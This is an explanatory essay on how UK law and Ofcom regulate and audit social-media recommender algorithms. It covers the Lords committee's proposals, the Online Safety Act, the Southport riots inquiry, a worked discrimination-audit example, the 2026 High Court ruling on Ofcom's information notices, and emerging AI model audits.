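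The government had already left out the duty towards democracy, defining harm by its physical or psychological effect on individuals. Lord Puttnam protested at this in *The violence in Washington shows the government must bring tech giants into line*, in the week that rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. That September, Alan Renwick, a professor of democratic politics at University College London, told MPs that harm to democracy had also disappeared from the draft bill. The government instead promised that platforms would have to protect "content of democratic importance", which made democracy a reason to keep political posts up rather than to limit their spread.

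In March 2022 the minister, Lord Parkinson, told the Lords that the bill would still cover some legal content harmful to adults, according to Hansard's *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)* (2022). The government dropped the duties on such content that November, after critics argued that they would lead platforms to censor legal speech. The Online Safety Act instead provides for the largest platforms to apply their own terms of service consistently and to offer adults tools to avoid certain content, such as posts that encourage self-harm. If a platform's terms allow legal misinformation, the Act does not oblige it to stop recommending that misinformation to adults.

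The Act does regulate recommender systems for illegal content and for children. Platforms must take account of their algorithms when they assess those risks and must design their services to reduce them. Ofcom's codes of practice set out how:

- For illegal content, riskier platforms that test changes to their recommender systems should measure whether a change would expose users to more of it. In June 2025 Ofcom also consulted on keeping potentially illegal posts out of recommendations until someone had reviewed them.
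- For children, riskier platforms should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of recommended feeds. They should also make other harmful content, such as violent or bullying posts, less prominent.

The measures for children are close to what the committee wanted, because they cover legal content and apply to the recommendation itself. But they cover only particular kinds of content, which do not include misinformation as such, and they apply whether or not a post has gone viral.

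The 2025 regulations also use recommendation and audience size to define the largest platforms. A service qualifies if it has a recommender system and more than 34 million monthly users in the United Kingdom, or more than seven million if users can also forward or share posts. This test is far easier to apply than one for every post, because Ofcom can count a platform's users without judging their posts.

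The law set stronger sanctions than the committee had asked for. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher, and Ofcom can ask a court to block a service. For companies with a global turnover above £180 million, the maximum is two and a half times what the committee proposed. However, a platform cannot be fined for recommending legal misinformation to adults in line with its terms.

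The Act still covers some threats to democracy because they involve crimes. In January 2026 a minister told MPs that platforms must act against foreign interference and illegal content related to elections, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026).

### The 2024 riots and the Commons inquiry

In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. False claims about the attacker's identity spread online, and riots followed in several towns and cities. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry and reported in July 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), the committee concluded that misinformation and hateful content, amplified by recommender algorithms, had partly driven the unrest. The committee also criticised the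 Online Safety Act for failing to deal with the amplification of legal but harmful content.

The MPs were confident about amplification, but they complained that the government lacked accurate, up-to-date information about how recommendation algorithms work, and asked it to commission independent research. Without that research, nobody can tell how much smaller the audience for the Southport rumours would have been in a chronological feed, or whether fewer people would have rioted.

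The MPs' main remedy, which resembled the one Avaaz had put to the Lords in 2020, was to make platforms give less prominence to content that fact-checkers had found misleading. The MPs did not want ministers or companies to act as arbiters of truth, and they would allow restrictions only if they were proportionate and necessary for purposes such as public safety or preventing disorder. This remedy is more precise than making platforms liable for anything harmful that goes viral, but it relies on fact-checkers, who are few and slow, and the worst of a riot may be over before they publish. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, the MPs also wanted the law to treat platforms as publishers, so that Ofcom could fine those that failed to address significant harm.

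The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, told the inquiry that platforms' advertising business already depends on censorship, takedowns and "shadow banning" (reducing the reach of a user's posts without telling them). If so, a duty to demote misleading posts would add to the pressure that advertisers already put on platforms.

The government agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but rejected several of its recommendations, including one for a new law on generative AI services. The government said the Act already covered AI-generated content, although Ofcom had told the MPs that the legal position was "not entirely clear".

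In their May 2026 response to a government consultation on children's wellbeing online, the MPs again urged ministers to adopt the 2025 recommendations and to introduce legislation in the new parliamentary session. Lewis Silkin reports that the Commons Education Committee asked for restrictions on infinite scrolling and algorithm-driven content for under-18s. Such restrictions would not require anyone to decide whether a post was true or harmful, but they would not change adults' feeds.

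## Audits of algorithms, inspection by Ofcom and later proposals for auditing AI

Ofcom cannot tell whether a platform keeps harmful posts out of children's feeds if it sees only what the platform chooses to show it. In 2020 the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee recommended three ways to check recommender systems:

- Platforms would audit every substantial change to their recommender systems for its effects on users with characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as race, sex, religion, disability and sexual orientation. They would share the results with Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on request.
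- Ofcom would carry out periodic audits of its own, with access to the training data and to comprehensive information on what each platform recommends.
- Ofcom could request any data relevant to whether a platform was meeting its duty of care.

The committee wanted platforms to audit themselves and Ofcom to audit them too. It did not propose a profession of outside auditors, like the accountants who check a company's books, but it did want Ofcom to use outside research expertise to interpret the data.

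Self-audits would be the most frequent check, but each platform would run its own tests. The committee did not say which changes count as "substantial", and a small change to one ranking weight can reorder a whole feed. Ofcom's audits could expose a platform that had chosen easy tests, and Ofcom could use its power to demand data to follow up a particular suspicion between audits.

An audit for discrimination usually requires knowing which users belong to which group. Many people never tell a platform their religion or whether they have a disability. The platform would have to ask them or guess, and guessing creates a new store of sensitive data. The committee did not say how platforms should handle this. Some tests don't need this information because they vary the content instead of the users.

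### How an audit works

The committee's main example was a dispute over advertising on YouTube. Some LGBT+ creators were suing the company in the United States, claiming that it disproportionately removed advertising from their videos, which cost them income. One study had found that videos lost their advertising if they used words related to LGBT+ people, such as "gay" and "lesbian", but that YouTube classed them as suitable for advertisers again when testers replaced those words with random ones such as "happy". Google told the committee that it could not comment on a live case.

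An auditor could test this systematically by uploading, say, 200 pairs of videos, where the two videos in each pair differ only in whether the title contains "gay" or "happy".

| Invented result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both videos keep their advertising | 150 |
| Both videos lose it | 20 |
| Only the "gay" version loses it | 27 |
| Only the "happy" version loses it | 3 |

The 170 pairs in which both videos had the same result are no evidence that the word matters. If the word made no difference, each version in the other 30 pairs would be equally likely to be the one that lost its advertising. The chance of a split of 27 to 3, or a more uneven one, would then be about 1 in 119,000, so the auditor can be confident that the word affects the decision.

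The replacement word, "happy", has nothing to do with sexuality, so this test cannot distinguish software that penalises gay people from software that penalises any mention of sexual orientation. Repeating the test with "heterosexual" as the replacement would help to tell them apart.

Under the Equality Act, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage, and it is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Software that penalised every mention of sexual orientation could discriminate indirectly, because LGBT+ creators probably mention it more often. The committee could not tell which kind of discrimination, if either, had occurred at YouTube. It suggested that platforms might already need to audit their algorithms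 to comply with the Act, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission might investigate.

Even a well-designed word swap can show only that a word affects the result, not why it does. The committee offered an "informed guess" that YouTube's training data contained more LGBT+ videos among the examples unsuitable for advertisers than among the suitable ones, perhaps because the unsuitable examples included sex education videos. An auditor with the training data could count the LGBT+ videos in each group. YouTube could then add suitable examples, retrain the software and repeat the test.

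Jennifer Cobbe told the committee that broad testing and representative training data could prevent discrimination against specific groups, but that companies would need legal incentives to do this. She also thought it exceptionally difficult, if not impossible, to remove all bias from a machine-learning system. A useful audit rule would therefore have to state how large a difference between groups is acceptable, but the committee's recommendation sets no such limit.

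The committee believed that this sort of auditing would probably have prevented the discrimination alleged at YouTube, its main example. But its proposed audits cover recommender systems, and the creators were complaining about advertising, so the recommendation, taken literally, would not cover their case.

### Political bias

The committee also considered audits for bias based on characteristics the Equality Act does not cover. It thought platforms might develop methods for detecting bias by social class, but it saw clear difficulties with political bias. Facebook, for example, bans praise of white nationalism, and the committee did not want an audit for political balance to reverse that ban. Someone would also have to decide which opinions to compare on platforms that operate worldwide.

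This is a good reason not to require political balance, but a weaker one not to measure political effects. Gauthier and colleagues had to classify posts to measure how far X's algorithm favoured conservative ones, but they did not have to decide what mix would be fair. Ofcom could publish such measurements without setting a target.

### What outsiders cannot see

Vint Cerf of Google argued that further transparency was not necessarily needed, because Google publishes its criteria for ranking pages and researchers can run experiments to see whether the results meet them. The committee replied that this was not true of YouTube.

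Under its programme for "borderline content", YouTube decided whether its recommender system could include a video at all. Google said that evaluators used the same published criteria for YouTube as for Google Search. However, the published guide contained only examples from Search and told evaluators to rate web pages on a scale from low to high quality, whereas the YouTube programme required a yes-or-no decision. The committee inferred that Google probably had a quite different document for YouTube. When members asked how Google identified borderline videos, it referred them to YouTube's community guidelines, which do not explain the process, and it gave no further details despite repeated questions. Google also said that outside experts helped its software to recognise authoritative answers, but did not tell the committee who they were.

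Without the criteria, a researcher can still study the recommendations, but YouTube tailors these to what each person has watched. Outsiders can look at the recommendations for someone with no viewing history, or create an artificial profile and give it a history. If a researcher uses a profile to watch ten conspiracy videos and YouTube then recommends another, the researcher learns that such a recommendation is possible, but not how many real people have watched those ten videos or what YouTube recommends to people who have also watched cookery and football videos.

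Avaaz used a version of this method. Its staff liked pages that had spread disinformation, then followed the recommendations they received. Alaphia Zoyab of Avaaz told the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee that "we are guessing what the algorithm does", and that she suspected the platforms did not know how their algorithms behaved either. If she was right, publishing the code or the criteria would not be enough, and someone would have to measure the system's effects on real users.

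Artificial profiles work better when a single bad result matters. The Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, was creating profiles resembling children of different ages to see whether platforms showed them unsuitable adverts. One gambling advert shown to a ten-year-old's profile would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew how many real children had seen it.

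### Gaming and secrecy

Google objected to disclosure, saying that people would exploit it. Katie O'Donovan told the committee that Google had published a paper on its search algorithm in its early days, and that websites soon began paying to game the system. Cobbe accepted that platforms had reasonable concerns about commercial secrecy, but said that showing an algorithm to a regulator carried less risk, because people who wanted to exploit it would not see it. Zoyab added that regulators routinely handle commercially sensitive information from other industries.

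The committee agreed that the danger of gaming was a reason not to publish more detail, but thought regulators could still be given access. This is a sound answer to Google, but it means the public must rely on a regulator whose evidence it cannot see. Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, faced this problem when it tried to find out how Ofcom had written its codes on illegal content. The National Archives' *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* records the group's concern that large platforms may have influenced Ofcom with arguments that nobody outside had been able to challenge. In January 2025 Babbs asked Ofcom about its meetings with companies including Meta, and Ofcom refused to disclose the details. Figueiredo's (2026) *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech* reports that a judge backed Ofcom's interpretation of the Communications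 Act in March 2026 and that the group said it would appeal.

Ofcom could keep a platform's ranking weights secret and still publish what it tested, how large an effect it found and what it told the platform to change. The committee did not require this disclosure, and under its recommendation on self-audits, platforms would send the results to two regulators only on request.

### Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act

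According to Hansard, the minister, Lord Parkinson, said in the Lords debate of March 2022 that Ofcom would be able to enter premises and inspect, operate and in some cases seize documents and equipment, and that it could use these powers on companies' algorithms. He did not mention audits for discrimination.

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue an information notice, which compels a company to provide any information that Ofcom needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can also require a company to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, as an algorithm operates or as the company runs a test that Ofcom has ordered. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* gives the example of examining what a platform recommends to children. This would overcome a weakness of artificial profiles, because Ofcom could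 ask for results from the system that serves real users.

UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* also had headings for "reports by skilled persons" and "powers of entry, inspection and audit", and the Act contains both. A skilled person is an expert who investigates a company's compliance and reports to Ofcom. The committee, which planned to use researchers, only partly anticipated this case-by-case use of outside expertise.

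| Committee's proposal | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms audit every substantial change for its effects on protected groups | Platforms assess the risks of a significant change before making it, and riskier ones should test changes to recommender systems | The assessments and tests concern illegal content and harm to children, not discrimination |
| Ofcom audits recommender systems periodically | Ofcom can watch algorithms at work, order tests, carry out audits and obtain experts' reports | Ofcom may use these powers but does not have to do so at regular intervals |
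| Ofcom can request any data relevant to the duty of care | Ofcom can issue information notices | A notice must be proportionate and serve Ofcom's online safety work |

The last condition limits what Ofcom can investigate. To repeat the YouTube word swap or measure the political slant of a feed, Ofcom would have to show how the results would help it carry out its online safety duties. The committee's proposed power to demand data had a similar limit, but the committee also wanted a wider duty of care that included harm to democracy.

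Ofcom's inspection powers are useful only if its staff can interpret what they find. Ofcom and the data-protection, competition and financial regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which they began to pool their knowledge. In July 2022 a peer told the Lords that the forum had made "great strides" towards a centre of excellence in auditing AI and algorithms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that online safety had added 450 people to Ofcom's staff by October 2026 and that it would still need more resources, according to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

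Cheshire also told the MPs that, until it investigated, Ofcom had not known what the AI chatbot Grok did to produce nudified images. The periodic audits that the Lords committee proposed would have given Ofcom a reason to examine systems before a scandal, although an audit of recommender systems would not have covered a tool that generates images.

### The court challenge by Meta, TikTok and X

In February 2026 Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X. It asked for six kinds of information, including the number of users and the number of appeals by British users against moderation decisions, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). It also asked how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British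 watchdog* (2026) reports. These figures could help Ofcom judge the results of moderation, but not how a ranking algorithm selected posts. The notices were therefore closer to the general power to demand data that the committee proposed than to its proposed audits.

The companies asked the High Court to declare the notices unlawful. They argued that Ofcom was evading the limits of a separate part of the Act, which lets it require platforms to produce transparency reports. Those reports cover less information than Ofcom had demanded, and that part of the Act could not have taken effect until June 2026. The court accepted that a public authority cannot use a general power to avoid the safeguards on a more specific one, but held that Ofcom had not done this. Transparency reports are meant to inform the public, while Ofcom wanted the data mainly for its own work and might not be allowed to publish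 it. The judges thought the companies' argument was so weak that they refused permission for it to proceed.

TikTok also argued that Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had invented a justification afterwards, "working in reverse". The court asked whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom had closed its mind. It accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the information all along. But a strong inclination is not unlawful, and Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

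X called the notice the most burdensome information request it had received from any regulator and said that complying would cost millions of pounds. The judges ruled on 30 October 2026 that the companies had failed to show that the burden was disproportionate, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. They also found that Ofcom did not need to carry out a general impact assessment for individual notices, as Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*.

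The judgment makes it harder for platforms to resist data requests just because Ofcom could later get some of the data, in less detail, from a published report. It does not settle how far Ofcom may go in demanding training data or live tests, which could be more intrusive. Using these powers also takes time and legal staff. Ofcom issued the notices in February and was still defending them eight months later, when Cheshire told MPs that its head of legal was one of two lawyers facing 50 from the three companies. After the ruling, Meta said that gathering information on this scale went beyond what was necessary or proportionate. Meta has separate cases against Ofcom over how fees and fines are calculated and how the Act classifies WhatsApp.

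### Audits of AI models

Newer schemes for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, rely more on outside auditors than the committee did. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that these auditors need more than a model's outputs, because a model may misbehave only on rare inputs that nobody thinks to try. Access to the model's internal numbers lets auditors search for such inputs more efficiently, and training records help them find the cause of a fault. Similarly, in the YouTube case, outsiders could detect the effect of a word but needed the training data to explain it.

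Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks, which Britain aims to persuade other countries to accept during its G20 presidency in 2027.

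The committee's answer on secrecy also applies to AI models, but security matters even more for them because an auditor who leaked a model's weights could let others copy the whole system. Regulators also need enough expertise to question an auditor's findings. The committee's rule requiring a new audit after every substantial change has an advantage over an annual audit, because a developer may release several models within a year.

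Recommender systems and general AI models need different tests. An auditor judges a recommender system by what it shows to whom, which requires data about real users. A general model can also be dangerous because of what it is able to do, such as help someone build a weapon, even if no user has yet asked it to. Records of past use cannot rule out such abilities, so the auditor has to try to make the model perform dangerous tasks.
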